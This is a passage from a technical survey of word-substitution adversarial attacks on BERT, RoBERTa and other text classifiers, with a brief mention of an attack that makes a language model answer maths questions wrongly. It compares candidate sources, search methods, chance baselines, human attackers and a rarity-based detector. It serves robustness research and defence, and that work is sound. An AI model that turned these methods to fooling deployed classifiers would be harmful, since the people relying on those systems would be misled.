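Chiang and Lee also measured what the lists contain. They started from news articles that TextFooler had altered to fool a BERT classifier. For each word TextFooler had changed, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources and sorted them using WordNet. The table gives the average number of words per list in each category. The rest of each list consists of inflected and derived forms of the original word.

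| Source | Synonyms in the sense used | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitted lists contain the most synonyms, but even they have a synonym in the right sense for only about one word in five, if no list has more than one. Their lack of antonyms is what counter-fitting was designed to achieve. Leaving the word visible gives BERT's lists more synonyms than hiding it does, as Vladika and colleagues' observations would suggest. (Chiang and Lee attribute the hidden-word method to BERT-Attack and the visible-word method to BAE, the reverse of how the inventors of the two attacks describe them. The counts belong to the methods, so this doesn't affect them.)

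TextFooler's final edits have almost the same composition as the counter-fitted lists. In an appendix, Chiang and Lee classify its replacements on the same articles and find that 0.8% were synonyms in the right sense, 3.3% were synonyms in another sense and 90.9% were other words. The corresponding shares in the lists of 30 are 0.7%, 3.4% and 90.7%. TextFooler's constraints and the victim model's responses must have determined which words it chose, but they didn't make synonyms any more common among its choices than in the lists.

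BAE's replacements differ a little more from the hidden-word lists they come from. Inflected and derived forms made up 7.7% of the replacements but 1.9% of the lists. BAE's strict sentence-similarity check could explain this, because Chiang and Lee found that such forms change a sentence's vector less than any other kind of replacement they tested. However, BAE and TextFooler changed different words, so the comparison isn't exact.

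PWWS takes all its candidates from WordNet synonym lists, but a word's list combines the synonyms of all its senses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend" for the intended sense and "urge" and "advocate" for another. Chiang and Lee found that, of the 26,600 replacements PWWS made in 4,140 news articles, 20.2% matched the word's sense in context and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. In one article, PWWS changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos" and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a passage about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

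The exact share is uncertain. An appendix to the 2023 revision gives 16.2% for the same number of replacements, and between 15.7% and 16.8% for three other victim models. An automatic tool also assigned each word's sense, and such tools make mistakes. By either figure, a large majority of PWWS's replacements have the wrong sense. PWWS and a BERT-based attack can therefore differ on a word even when both have many candidates, because only the BERT-based attack's candidates depend on the sentence.

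### Is WordNet too narrow a standard?

These counts treat WordNet as the authority on synonyms, but a word can be a good substitute without being a synonym. "Announces" would suit the headline about the launch date, although it doesn't mean "sets". Chiang and Lee defend being a WordNet synonym as a minimum requirement, arguing that a word that isn't a synonym is less likely to be a valid replacement. They acknowledge that they didn't ask people to judge the large group of other words.

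Research on lexical substitution, the task of finding a word that can replace another in a given sentence, gives some idea of how much a reference list can miss. In *What Substitutes Tell Us*, Kremer, Erk and colleagues (2014) built a large collection of substitutes for words in running English text, which has become a standard benchmark. In *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) argue that people find it easier to judge a suggested substitute than to think of one, so they asked people whether suggestions from a thesaurus were appropriate in each sentence. This produced 4.1 times as many substitutes per word as the largest earlier benchmark, at the same quality.

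Vladika and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested their own method. For 12% to 54% of the words, depending on the benchmark, none of the method's top three suggestions was on the human list, though several of the rejected suggestions look reasonable. For "It hissed thoughtfully", most of the people they surveyed preferred "whisper", "say" and "mutter" to the benchmark's "buzz", "hoot" and "say". The survey was small (21 close colleagues), and it concerned a method built to produce good substitutes, not the lower-ranked words in a list of 30.

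The objection is therefore right about the precise counts, but most of the listed words are still unacceptable. If WordNet missed acceptable words at the rate *Swords* found for the earlier benchmark, a counter-fitted list would contain about five acceptable words out of 30, even counting synonyms in the wrong sense. No plausible standard would accept "toys" or "larsen" as a replacement for "sets".

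Human judgements also suggest that many of the substitutions in finished attacks are poor. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people about individual replacements made by four attacks on BERT. They combined the answers with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks didn't preserve the meaning. That figure is for whole attacks, and the share of bad replacements could be much lower. For example, if half of all replacements were acceptable and an attack made five independent ones, all five would be acceptable only about 3% of the time.

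Attacks did much better on a looser test, in which Zang and colleagues asked people only whether an altered film review still had its original sentiment. It did in 65.5% to 74.5% of cases, compared with 90% for unaltered reviews. The differences between attacks using counter-fitted vectors, WordNet and HowNet weren't statistically significant. Very different candidate lists can therefore preserve the label about equally often.

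This doesn't affect the Jaccard figures, which require no definition of a synonym, but it does affect how to interpret them. Much of the difference between these lists comes from words that aren't substitutes for the original word at all. If both lists were full of good synonyms but shared few words, that would suggest instead that English offers many ways to say the same thing.

### Newer sources of candidates

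Nobody appears to have repeated either measurement on the embeddings of newer language models. The closest recent work is *MSCR* (2025), an attack that changes one word of a mathematics question to make a language model answer wrongly. It pools up to ten neighbours from the victim model's own embedding table, up to five WordNet synonyms, and the words BERT predicts with a probability above 10% (at most nine). One successful edit replaced "Josh" with "he", which a thesaurus would not offer but BERT plausibly would. *MSCR* describes the three sources as complementary, which fits the low overlaps in *SemRoDe*, but it doesn't report how many candidates came from more than one source or which source supplied the successful replacements.

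Its first source would be the most useful to measure because it takes neighbours from the victim model's own embedding space. Comparing those neighbours with a counter-fitted list would show directly how much the two spaces differ around each word.

Older sources also remain in use. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which attacks models that handle both images and text, takes its substitutes from a table of counter-fitted vectors and uses BERT only for words missing from that table. According to the paper, a masked language model relies on context alone and may propose words with a different meaning. For most words, the candidates therefore come from the same kind of table that the genetic attack used in 2018, so HQA-VLAttack is likely to choose the same substitutions as TextFooler more often than the same ones as an attack based on WordNet or BERT, whichever model is the victim.

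## Checking how much choice the embedding space leaves

If the constraints leave two attacks with the same single replacement for a word, the attacks can only agree on it, whatever the victim model does. So interpreting an agreement score requires first counting how many words each attack could have changed and how many replacements it had for each.

That number depends partly on neighbourhood sparsity, which is how few words lie within a given distance of a word in an embedding space. (Perturbation sparsity is something else, namely how few positions of a text an attack changes.)

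### Most words have no close neighbour

The counter-fitted table in the TextAttack library contains 65,713 words. For each one, Berger and colleagues counted the other words whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.9, meaning the two vectors are at most 26 degrees apart. The average word has 0.72 such neighbours, and the average among words that have any is 2.63.

Words without neighbours add nothing to the total, so the share of words that have at least one is 0.72/2.63, or 27%. An attack with this threshold can replace at most about 18,000 of the words in the table. The number may be lower because a candidate must also have the right part of speech and keep the sentence similar to the original.

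Yoo and colleagues adopted this strict threshold for their benchmark because Morris and colleagues had found that high thresholds help to preserve meaning. In the survey by Morris and colleagues, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree" that the meaning is preserved, altered film reviews scored an average of 3.37 under TextFooler's own constraints and 4.18 under the stricter ones.

Counter-fitting may help explain why close neighbours are so rare. Neighbours are mutual, so 0.72 per word amounts to about 23,700 pairs in the table, fewer than the 31,828 synonym pairs that Mrkšić and colleagues' method pulls together directly. The library's table was built from Paragram vectors, which were also trained on the paraphrase database that supplied those synonyms. Many of the close pairs could therefore come from the original synonym list, though this is a guess until someone compares the two.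 If it is right, two attacks that agree under the strict threshold may only be reproducing a list that predates both.

### The effect on the chance baseline

Two attacks that pick at random from the same k candidates agree with probability 1/k. Averaged over many words, this probability is at least 1 divided by the average number of candidates. Words that have any neighbours have 2.63 on average, so random picks for these words agree at least 1/2.63, or 38%, of the time, compared with 2% for lists of 50.

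Random picks probably agree well over 38% of the time, because agreement rises when some words have far fewer candidates than others. Suppose four words have 1, 1, 2 and 6 candidates. The average is 2.5, but random picks agree (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6)/4, or 67%, of the time. Most of that agreement comes from the words with a single candidate, where it is automatic, so it makes sense to leave those words out when scoring replacements.

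Sparsity also raises the baseline for positions. In the earlier example of a 20-word text in which each attack changes two words, the expected Jaccard index was about 0.07. If only five of the words have a permitted replacement, which is roughly 27% of 20, there are ten possible pairs of positions. One matches the other attack's pair exactly, six share one position with it and three share none, so the expected index is (1 + 6/3)/10, or 0.30.

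| Words that both attacks can replace | Expected position agreement, two changes each |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 |

A position agreement of 0.30 is therefore more than four times the level expected by chance if the attacks could have changed any word, but equal to it if they could have changed only five. The chance baseline for edit agreement rises even more. With five replaceable words and a 38% chance of matching at each shared position, it is about 0.11, around 80 times the 0.001 calculated for lists of 50.

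### Whether the figures hold in running text

Berger and colleagues count each word in the table once in their averages, however common it is. A real text consists mostly of common words, which may have more or fewer close neighbours than rare ones, so we can't assume the 27% applies to real text.

The attacks' query counts allow a rough check of how many replacements are permitted per word. One attack goes through a text in random order and tries one random permitted replacement for each word. It makes one query for the unaltered text and one for each word it tries, skipping words with no permitted replacement. On film reviews it averaged 5.4 queries, so it tried about 4.4 words in a review of about 20. Another attack also takes the words in random order but tries every permitted replacement for each. It averaged 12.5 queries, 11.5 of them for replacements. Dividing 11.5 by 4.4 gives about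 2.6 replacements per word.

These estimates assume that the averages include failed attacks, and they are a little low because a successful attack stops before it reaches the remaining words. Still, they are close to the five replaceable words in the example and to the 2.63 in the vocabulary. The match for positions is partly luck, because the attacks are not allowed to change function words, so the 4.4 words come from perhaps ten content words. That share, about 44%, is well above the vocabulary's 27%, which suggests that the content words in these reviews have more close neighbours than the average word in the table.

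For SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, the same calculation gives only about 1.6 replaceable words per pair, with 2.5 replacements each. Two attacks that both fool the model on such a pair will often have changed the same word because it was the only one they could replace.

Other sources of candidate substitutes need their own counts. Zang and colleagues found that the genetic attack's source, at its looser similarity limit, gave an average of 3.3 to 3.4 substitutes per word in three datasets, while HowNet gave 11 to 14. If those averages leave out words with no substitutes, two random picks for the same word would match at least 29% of the time using the first source and at least 7% using HowNet. An agreement rate that is near chance for one source can therefore be far above chance for another.

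### Does any choice work?

Berger and colleagues also tested how much a search method adds when so little choice remains. They attacked BERT classifiers on the film reviews and on SNLI under three settings. The first and strictest, from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, requires the same part of speech, a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a BERTScore of at least 0.9. BERTScore compares two texts using BERT's vectors for their tokens. The second loosens both thresholds to 0.7. The third has no constraints beyond limiting substitutes to the 50 nearest neighbours.

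The greedy attack tests every permitted replacement at every position, keeps the best and repeats. The simplest attacks go through the text once in random order and try one replacement for each word: a random candidate, the farthest one or the closest one. They keep the replacement only if it moves the victim towards a wrong label. Repeated random sampling does the same but continues after the first pass until the label flips or it runs out of queries. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

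| Attack | Reviews, 0.9 | Reviews, 0.7 | Reviews, none | SNLI, 0.9 | SNLI, 0.7 | SNLI, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6 | 84.6 | 100.0 | 19.9 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| Random order, best replacement | 16.8 | 76.7 | 99.6 | 18.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3 | 63.9 | 98.7 | 18.7 | 84.5 | 99.9 |
| Farthest candidate | 12.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 | 11.6 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| Random candidate | 11.5 | 33.6 | 68.3 | 10.1 | 47.3 | 70.0 |
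| Closest candidate | 11.1 | 27.0 | 55.5 | 7.9 | 32.0 | 58.0 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that the strict constraints restrict the search so much that "any choice will work". Their results only partly support this. Under those constraints, even the greedy attack finds no choice that works for about four texts in five. Choosing well still matters where success is possible, because a single random pass achieves 56% of the greedy attack's success rate on reviews and 51% on SNLI.

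In the second row of the table, the attack tests every replacement instead of picking one at random, but still takes the words in random order. This raises success on reviews from 11.5% to 16.8%, more than half of the way to the greedy attack's 20.6%. On SNLI, it closes 8.2 points of the 9.8-point gap. So although a replaceable word has only two or three candidates, the victim model's output varies enough between them that picking the right one matters more than the order in which the attack takes the words.

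Repeated sampling is better evidence for Berger and colleagues' view, since it comes within about three points of the greedy attack on reviews and about one on SNLI. With 2.63 candidates for a word, five random draws have a 91% chance of including any particular one, against 10% with 50 candidates. Repeated sampling can therefore test nearly everything the constraints allow. But it is also a search, because it queries the victim model after every draw. It is also allowed to change the same word more than once, unlike the greedy attack. Its success shows that the candidate lists are short enough to search exhaustively, but not that any candidate on them would work.

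The results for Berger and colleagues' own method support the same conclusion. It samples up to ten neighbours of a word to estimate which direction in the embedding space would hurt the victim model most. On reviews under the strict constraints, it succeeded 20.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.0 over three runs. They take this as a sign that it had too few words to sample from. In a comparison of edits, a randomised attack may therefore show almost no variation between runs simply because it samples every permitted candidate each time.

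#### Looser thresholds

Search makes the biggest difference at the 0.7 threshold. On reviews, the gap between the greedy attack and repeated sampling is 3 points under the strict constraints, 21 at 0.7 and 1 with no constraints. With no constraints, so many replacements fool the model that even an attack choosing the closest neighbour succeeds more than half the time. In that setting, the single random pass changed half the words in a review, so its success isn't strong evidence that the model is fragile.

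This makes thresholds around 0.7 more useful for comparing edits. The attacks have enough candidates to choose differently, and enough of those candidates fail against the victim model that the choice matters. The query counts imply that the random attack tried at least 7.5 words per review, with an average of at least seven candidates per word. The lowest possible chance agreement on replacements is therefore at most 14%, down from 38%. The position baseline falls much less, because attacks also change more words when the constraints are looser. If two attacks each change three of eight replaceable words at random, the expected index is still 0.26.

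With a looser threshold, more of the successful edits change the meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measured this for an attack on small language models, using a similarity threshold between whole questions instead of words. At a threshold of 0.75 every attack seemed to succeed, but a stricter check of whether the original and altered questions implied each other rejected 93% of the results. At 0.80 it rejected 86%, and final success rose from 6.7% to 14.3%. A comparison of attacks could use a loose threshold for the search and then score agreement only on edits that pass a separate check of meaning.

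#### Distance as a shared rule

In all six settings, the farthest candidate did better than a random one and the closest did worse. The differences are too small to mean much on reviews under the strict constraints, but they are clear in the other settings and reach 23 points with no constraints. Substituting a more distant word in the attack's embedding space thus tends to affect the victim model more, even though the victim model doesn't use those embeddings. Some of this may be because a more distant word is less likely to mean the same thing, in which case the victim model may be right to change its answer.

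Two attacks that always tried the farthest permitted candidate would propose the same replacement for each word without querying the victim model. The random baseline doesn't account for such agreement. A simple check is to count how often the shared replacement is the farthest or closest candidate on the list.

#### Other sources of candidates

In their benchmark, Yoo and colleagues compared greedy search with a random word order for three candidate sources, attacking BERT on film reviews.

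| Source | Greedy | Random word order | Share of greedy's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 20.6% | 17.6% | 85% |
| WordNet | 59.4% | 53.4% | 90% |
| HowNet | 78.6% | 48.8% | 62% |

The order matters most with HowNet, which also has the longest lists of substitutes. This fits the idea that search helps more when there are more substitutes to choose from, but the constraints also differed between the sources, and the pattern doesn't hold on every dataset. On longer reviews from Yelp, a random order kept 76% of the greedy search's success with counter-fitted vectors and 78% with HowNet. On SNLI, it kept more than 90% with all three sources.

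### How long the list has to be

Attacks limit the choice of substitutes by capping the number of candidates as well as by setting a similarity threshold. *SemRoDe* varied this cap for TextFooler attacks on two BERT classifiers of film reviews, an ordinary one and one trained with the paper's own method to resist word substitutions. Both were about 86% accurate before the attack. The last column adds the chance that two random picks from a shared list as long as the cap would match.

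| Candidates per word | Accuracy after attack, ordinary BERT | Accuracy after attack, resistant BERT | Random picks that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 75.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 44.6% | 56.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 33.8% | 51.8% | 10% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 39.4% | 2% |
| 100 | 12.0% | 32.6% | 1% |
| 150 | 12.0% | 32.6% | 0.7% |

Most of the damage to the ordinary model comes from the first 50 candidates. Going from 50 to 100 lowers its accuracy by less than two points, and going to 150 changes nothing for either model. The extra words may not have been useful, or other limits may have already removed them. Judging by Chiang and Lee's synonym counts, a longer list would mostly add words that don't preserve the meaning.

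Short candidate lists also hide differences between victim models. With one candidate per word, the two classifiers are within a point of each other, but with 50 they are nearly 26 points apart. If a list is too short to show that one model is much more robust than another, the edits attacks choose from it can't show much about the models either.

The number of candidates before the constraints apply can be misleading. In another experiment, *SemRoDe* kept 50 candidates per word and varied the minimum sentence similarity. At a minimum of 0.96, the ordinary model's accuracy was still 62.2%. TextFooler reduced accuracy further with only five candidates at the usual minimum of 0.84. The word-similarity threshold can have an even larger effect, as Morris and colleagues found on all five of their datasets, not just the film reviews.

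Fixing the list length is still a sensible first step, and *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) includes a maximum number of synonyms per word among its benchmark limits. But a fixed length and a threshold treat words with no close neighbours differently. *PivotAttack* takes a fixed number of nearest neighbours from counter-fitted vectors, so such a word gets distant ones, whereas an attack with a threshold of 0.9 can't change it at all. *S-GBT* (2026), which trains models to resist substitutions, applies both limits, taking the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe's space.

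Comparing an attack that has a threshold with one that has only a cap changes the baseline again. Suppose the first attack can change five words of a 20-word text, the second can change all 20, and each changes two at random. Their expected position agreement is back at 0.07, because the second attack will usually pick words that the first wasn't allowed to change. A low score between such attacks could therefore come entirely from their constraints. Scoring them again on only the words that both could replace would help show whether it does.

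## Comparing which words are replaced and what replaces them

When the constraints allow more than one edit, two attacks' edits can match in position, replacement or both. Published comparisons mostly profile each attack separately, measuring where its edits fall in a text, how common the new words are and how far they are from the old ones. These profiles can show that two attacks made different edits, but attacks with the same profile may still have changed different words.

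### Four ways to rank words

An attack that works down an importance ranking first has to score each word. Yoo and colleagues tested four ways of doing this. Write P for the probability that the victim model gives to the text's correct label. The score of a word is then:

- deletion (as in TextFooler): the fall in P when the attack deletes the word;
- masking (as in DeepWordBug): the fall in P when the attack puts a marker for an unknown word in its place;
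- weighting by the best replacement (as in PWWS): the masking score multiplied by the largest fall in P that any of the word's candidates produces;
- gradient: the length of the gradient of the victim's error with respect to the word's vector, which estimates how fast the error can grow as that vector moves.

These rules can put the same words in different orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that masking "delights" in the film review from the first section lowers P by 0.30 and masking "surprises" lowers it by 0.20, so a ranking by masking puts "delights" first. If the best replacement for "delights" lowers P by only 0.10 and the best one for "surprises" lowers it by 0.40, the weighted scores are 0.03 and 0.08, and "surprises" comes first. The orders differ because deletion and masking measure how much the victim relies on a word, without accounting for how much the available replacements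 lower P.

Weighting takes more queries because the attack has to try every candidate for every word before it makes its first edit. On Yelp reviews, with candidates from HowNet, an attack on BERT needed an average of 1,300 queries with the weighted ranking and 364 with the deletion ranking. The gradient ranking needed only 189, but it requires access to the victim model's internals.

### What changes when only the ranking changes

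Yoo and colleagues varied only the search method, keeping the victim model, texts, candidate lists and constraints fixed. The table shows their results for BERT with candidates from HowNet, the source with the longest lists. The last column covers only the reviews on which every search method succeeded.

| Search | Success, film reviews | Success, Yelp | Success, SNLI | Words changed, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
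| Greedy (tests every swap at every step) | 78.6% | 93.2% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| Ranking weighted by best replacement | 73.6% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 3.1% |
| Ranking by masking | 53.6% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 4.7% |
| Ranking by deletion | 53.6% | 91.9% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| Ranking by gradient | 56.6% | 77.6% | 68.4% | 5.6% |
| Random order | 48.8% | 72.3% | 82.6% | 7.5% |
| Genetic | 80.0% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 4.2% |
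| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 96.6% | 89.1% | 6.1% |

On the film reviews, ranking by deletion beats a random order by only 5 points, while weighting by the best replacement adds another 20, so how well an attack could replace a word mattered more than how much the victim model relied on it. On Yelp, the deletion ranking alone accounts for most of the gain. Unlike the others, the gradient ranking does worse than a random order on SNLI, by 14 points. With the other two candidate sources it does about as well as deletion, and Yoo and colleagues found that deletion and masking matched or beat the gradient ranking in 12 of 15 settings.

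Position agreement between the searches is limited because they change different numbers of words. On Yelp, it can be at most about 0.6 between the weighted and deletion rankings and about a third between the greedy search and the random order, assuming the ratio of changed words is similar across reviews. So two attacks with the same victim and candidates can score well below 1 just because their ranking rules differ. Deletion and masking have almost the same success rates and change almost the same number of words, which suggests that they produce similar orders, but Yoo and colleagues did not compare the orders.

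Particle swarm succeeds most often on the film reviews and on Yelp, but on Yelp it changes more than twice as many words as the greedy search. Many of its edits must therefore be unnecessary, and they lower its agreement with any other attack. One remedy is to restore the original words one at a time before scoring, keeping each restoration if the victim model's label is still wrong.

### One position, four replacements

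The best material for comparing edits comes from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), in which 43 crowdworkers attacked a film-review classifier built on RoBERTa. Each worker received four reviews and changed single words over at least 15 rounds, seeing the classifier's new prediction after each round. The interface also coloured every word by its saliency, the masking score described above. They were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact. This produced 170 attacked reviews, and the researchers also ran TextFooler, Genetic, BAE and SememePSO on the same reviews.

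People flipped the label of 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 38.2% for Genetic, 43.0% for BAE, 99.4% for TextFooler and 100% for SememePSO. They needed about 11 queries per success, while SememePSO needed about 141,000. But other people judged that only 58% of the successful human attacks kept their original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the four algorithms.

One of the reviews contains the phrase "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". BAE, TextFooler and SememePSO each changed only one word in the review, "dullest". TextFooler replaced it with "neatest", SememePSO with "deepest" and BAE with "liest", a fragment of a word. The human attacker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and also changed six other words. Genetic failed after keeping "dullest" and making 14 other changes, including turning "pop in this movie" into "dad in this movie".

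The three successful algorithms have a position agreement of 1 and a replacement agreement of 0. The shared position is unlikely to be luck, since three random picks would coincide only once in 1,600 tries even if just 40 of the review's 87 words were open to change. It seems that all three algorithms replaced "dullest" because the victim model relied on it, and used different replacements because they drew candidates from different sources. "Neatest" and "deepest" are not really synonyms of "dullest", but readers still rated all three altered reviews as very negative because the rest of the text is. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it can't show how often algorithms replace the same word with different ones.

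### Where the edits fall

In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) examined the same data edit by edit. They kept only the attacked reviews whose sentiment, according to readers, had not changed. The table gives their averages across successful and failed attacks combined.

| Attacker | Where the edits fall | Replaced words with sentiment | Replacements with sentiment | Cosine distance | Fall in log frequency |
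|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | More at start and end | 22.9% | 20.7% | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| TextFooler | More at start and end | 19.8% | 14.2% | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| SememePSO | More at start and end | 21.8% | 20.8% | 0.66 | 2.4 |
| BAE | Evenly | 16.5% | 4.3% | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Genetic | Evenly | 19.7% | 14.3% | 0.44 | 1.5 |

Genetic's spread is even because it samples words in proportion to how many synonyms they have. The difference between TextFooler and BAE is harder to explain. Both rank words by saliency, and here they attacked the same victim model on the same reviews, so they should have started with nearly the same words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin note the difference but don't explain it.

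Failed attacks may be the cause, since they work through the whole ranking and change words all over the text. TextFooler hardly ever failed, whereas BAE failed on more than half of the reviews. Of the words that BAE replaced, 19.3% had sentiment value in successful attacks, 15.8% in failed ones and 16.5% overall, which implies that only about a fifth of its edits came from successful attacks. The same calculation for Genetic gives a fifth or a little less.

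The sentiment figures support this explanation. Over all attacks, BAE replaced sentiment words less often than TextFooler did (16.5% against 19.8%), but in successful attacks it replaced them about as often (19.3% against 19.8%). The position patterns may also be more alike when only successful attacks are counted. Replotting the existing data for just the reviews on which both attacks succeeded would test this. Until then, the contrast between TextFooler and BAE is weak evidence that they prefer different positions.

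#### The same pattern for different reasons

Like TextFooler, people favoured the start and end of a review, but they weren't following the saliency colours. The correlation between a word's saliency and how early people changed it was only −0.05. Their edits also lowered the classifier's confidence about equally at the start, middle and end, so the ends were not especially vulnerable. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin suggest that readers pay more attention to the start and end of a text. TextFooler does follow saliency, and reviewers often state their verdict in the first or last sentence, which could be enough to explain why it favours the same positions.

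People's attacks still succeeded more often when they replaced more salient words, with a correlation of 0.26 between success and the mean saliency of the replaced words.

About four in five replaced words have no sentiment value, whether people or algorithms made the edits. This suggests that attacks on a sentiment classifier mostly replace words that don't express sentiment, although the figure depends on a fixed word list, which will miss words that express an opinion only in context. The replacements differ more than the replaced words do. Only 4.3% of BAE's replacements have sentiment value, a fifth of the share for people or SememePSO.

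### How far the new words lie from the old

The cosine distances in the table are calculated from counter-fitted GloVe vectors. Genetic has the smallest average distance, slightly below the average for people, and the two attacks that don't draw their candidates from counter-fitted vectors have the largest. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin note that TextFooler's distances are larger than Genetic's, although both attacks use counter-fitted vectors. This is probably because Genetic has a stricter limit on word similarity.

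TextFooler's average distance of 0.57 is odd, because the attack's minimum word similarity of 0.5 should rule out any distance above 0.5. The researchers probably measured distances in one counter-fitted table while the TextAttack library searched another, built from Paragram. If so, a word can be a close neighbour in one table and a distant one in the other, even though both tables were corrected for synonyms and antonyms in the same way. Distances to "nearest neighbours" should therefore be measured in the table that the attack searched.

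BAE's average also leaves out its strangest edits. Only 58% of its word pairs had vectors in the table, compared with 76% to 83% for the other attacks, because many of its replacements are fragments such as "liest".

### Rarer replacements

Every attacker in the table replaced words with less common ones. The table gives the drop in frequency as a natural logarithm, so TextFooler's 2.5 means that its typical replacement occurs about a twelfth as often in the classifier's training data as the original. The figure is an eleventh for SememePSO, a seventh for BAE and between a fourth and a fifth for Genetic. People's replacements were a little over half as common as the originals, perhaps partly because people sometimes used everyday opposites, such as "worst" for "best" and "hate" for "love", which a synonym list would not offer.

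*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) includes a control that tests whether attacks seek out rare words because models handle them badly. It compares PWWS and Genetic with two simple baselines. The random attack picks words at random and replaces each with a random WordNet synonym, without querying the victim model. The prioritised attack also picks words at random, but replaces each with the synonym that most lowers the victim's confidence in the correct label. The main victim was a RoBERTa classifier, tested on 2,000 long IMDb film reviews and 1,821 single sentences from the SST-2 dataset. Before any attack, its accuracy was 93.4% on the reviews and 94.9% on the sentences.

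| Attack | Log frequency, reviews | Accuracy after attack, reviews | Log frequency, sentences | Accuracy after attack, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 → 3.4 | 87.3% | 5.4 → 2.1 | 87.2% |
| Prioritised | 7.6 → 3.6 | 41.5% | 5.4 → 2.1 | 68.9% |
| Genetic | 6.5 → 3.7 | 47.7% | 4.4 → 1.9 | 40.8% |
| PWWS | 6.9 → 4.4 | 41.0% | 4.8 → 2.9 | 57.4% |

Filling a review with rare words is not enough to fool this classifier. On the reviews, random swaps lower the log frequency by 4.2, so the replacements are about 1/67 as common as the originals. PWWS lowers it by 2.5, so its replacements are about 1/12 as common. But random swaps reduce the classifier's accuracy by only 6 points, while PWWS reduces it by 52.

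PWWS also ranks its positions and had no cap on edits, whereas the baselines could change at most 20% of the words. The prioritised attack, by contrast, draws its positions and synonyms from the same pools as the random attack, has the same cap, and uses equally rare replacements. It differs only in using the victim model's response, which lowers accuracy on the reviews from 87.3% to 41.5%.

The rarity of the replacements must therefore come largely from the candidate lists. Most words in any text are common ones, so a word picked from it is probably common. A dictionary lists that word's synonyms regardless of how often people use them, so most will be rarer. This alone may explain why two attacks both choose rare words.

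#### The victim can add to the effect

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues repeated the attacks on two older kinds of classifier, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM). Comparing the random and prioritised attacks on each classifier shows whether its responses lead the attack to choose rarer words. The figures below are the average log frequencies of the replacements, excluding words that never occur in the training data.

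| Victim | Reviews, random | Reviews, prioritised | Sentences, random | Sentences, prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CNN | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| LSTM | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

When the victim is the LSTM, the most harmful synonyms are rarer than randomly chosen ones, and on the reviews they are less than a third as common. With RoBERTa they are no rarer, and the CNN lies in between. Random swaps also do more damage to the older networks, lowering the LSTM's accuracy on reviews from 83.1% to 64.7%. This may be because RoBERTa splits a rare word into more familiar pieces, while the older networks have a single vector for the whole word and few examples to learn how to use it. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but the table shows that the role of rarity depends on the victim.

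#### What the detector shows

The same paper uses word rarity to detect attacks. Its detector replaces each word below a frequency threshold with the most common of that word's WordNet synonyms and GloVe neighbours. If these replacements lower the classifier's confidence in its label by more than a set amount, the detector reports an attack. The highest F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 91.4%.

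That score is for the prioritised baseline on long reviews, and the researchers had also used the prioritised attack to set the frequency threshold. Against the published attacks on the same reviews, F1 was 85.4% for Genetic and 82.3% for PWWS. On single sentences, it was 67.7% and 74.2% respectively.

Good detection doesn't prove that rarity made the edits harmful, because undoing an edit restores the correct label regardless of why the edit worked. In one example, PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", and the detector restored both original words.

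When the detector replaced only words absent from the CNN's training data, the CNN's accuracy on reviews attacked by PWWS rose from 10.2% to 27.4%. When it replaced rare words in general, accuracy rose to 70.2%. Unknown words therefore account for only part of the drop in the CNN's accuracy.

### Attacks that succeed with common words

Rare words are not sufficient, and a counterexample from Hauser and colleagues shows that they are not necessary either. The researchers recorded how often the original and replacement words occur in the training data of two BERT classifiers, one for news articles (AG News) and one for Yelp reviews. The table gives the medians.

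| Attack | Occurrences, news | Success, news | Occurrences, Yelp | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 → 18 | 85.0% | 4,240 → 19 | 90.5% |
| PWWS | 889 → 24 | 65.0% | 5,715 → 13 | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 585 → 344 | 79.4% | 4,521 → 3,398 | 93.5% |
| BAE | 617 → 4 | 14.3% | 4,601 → 44 | 31.5% |

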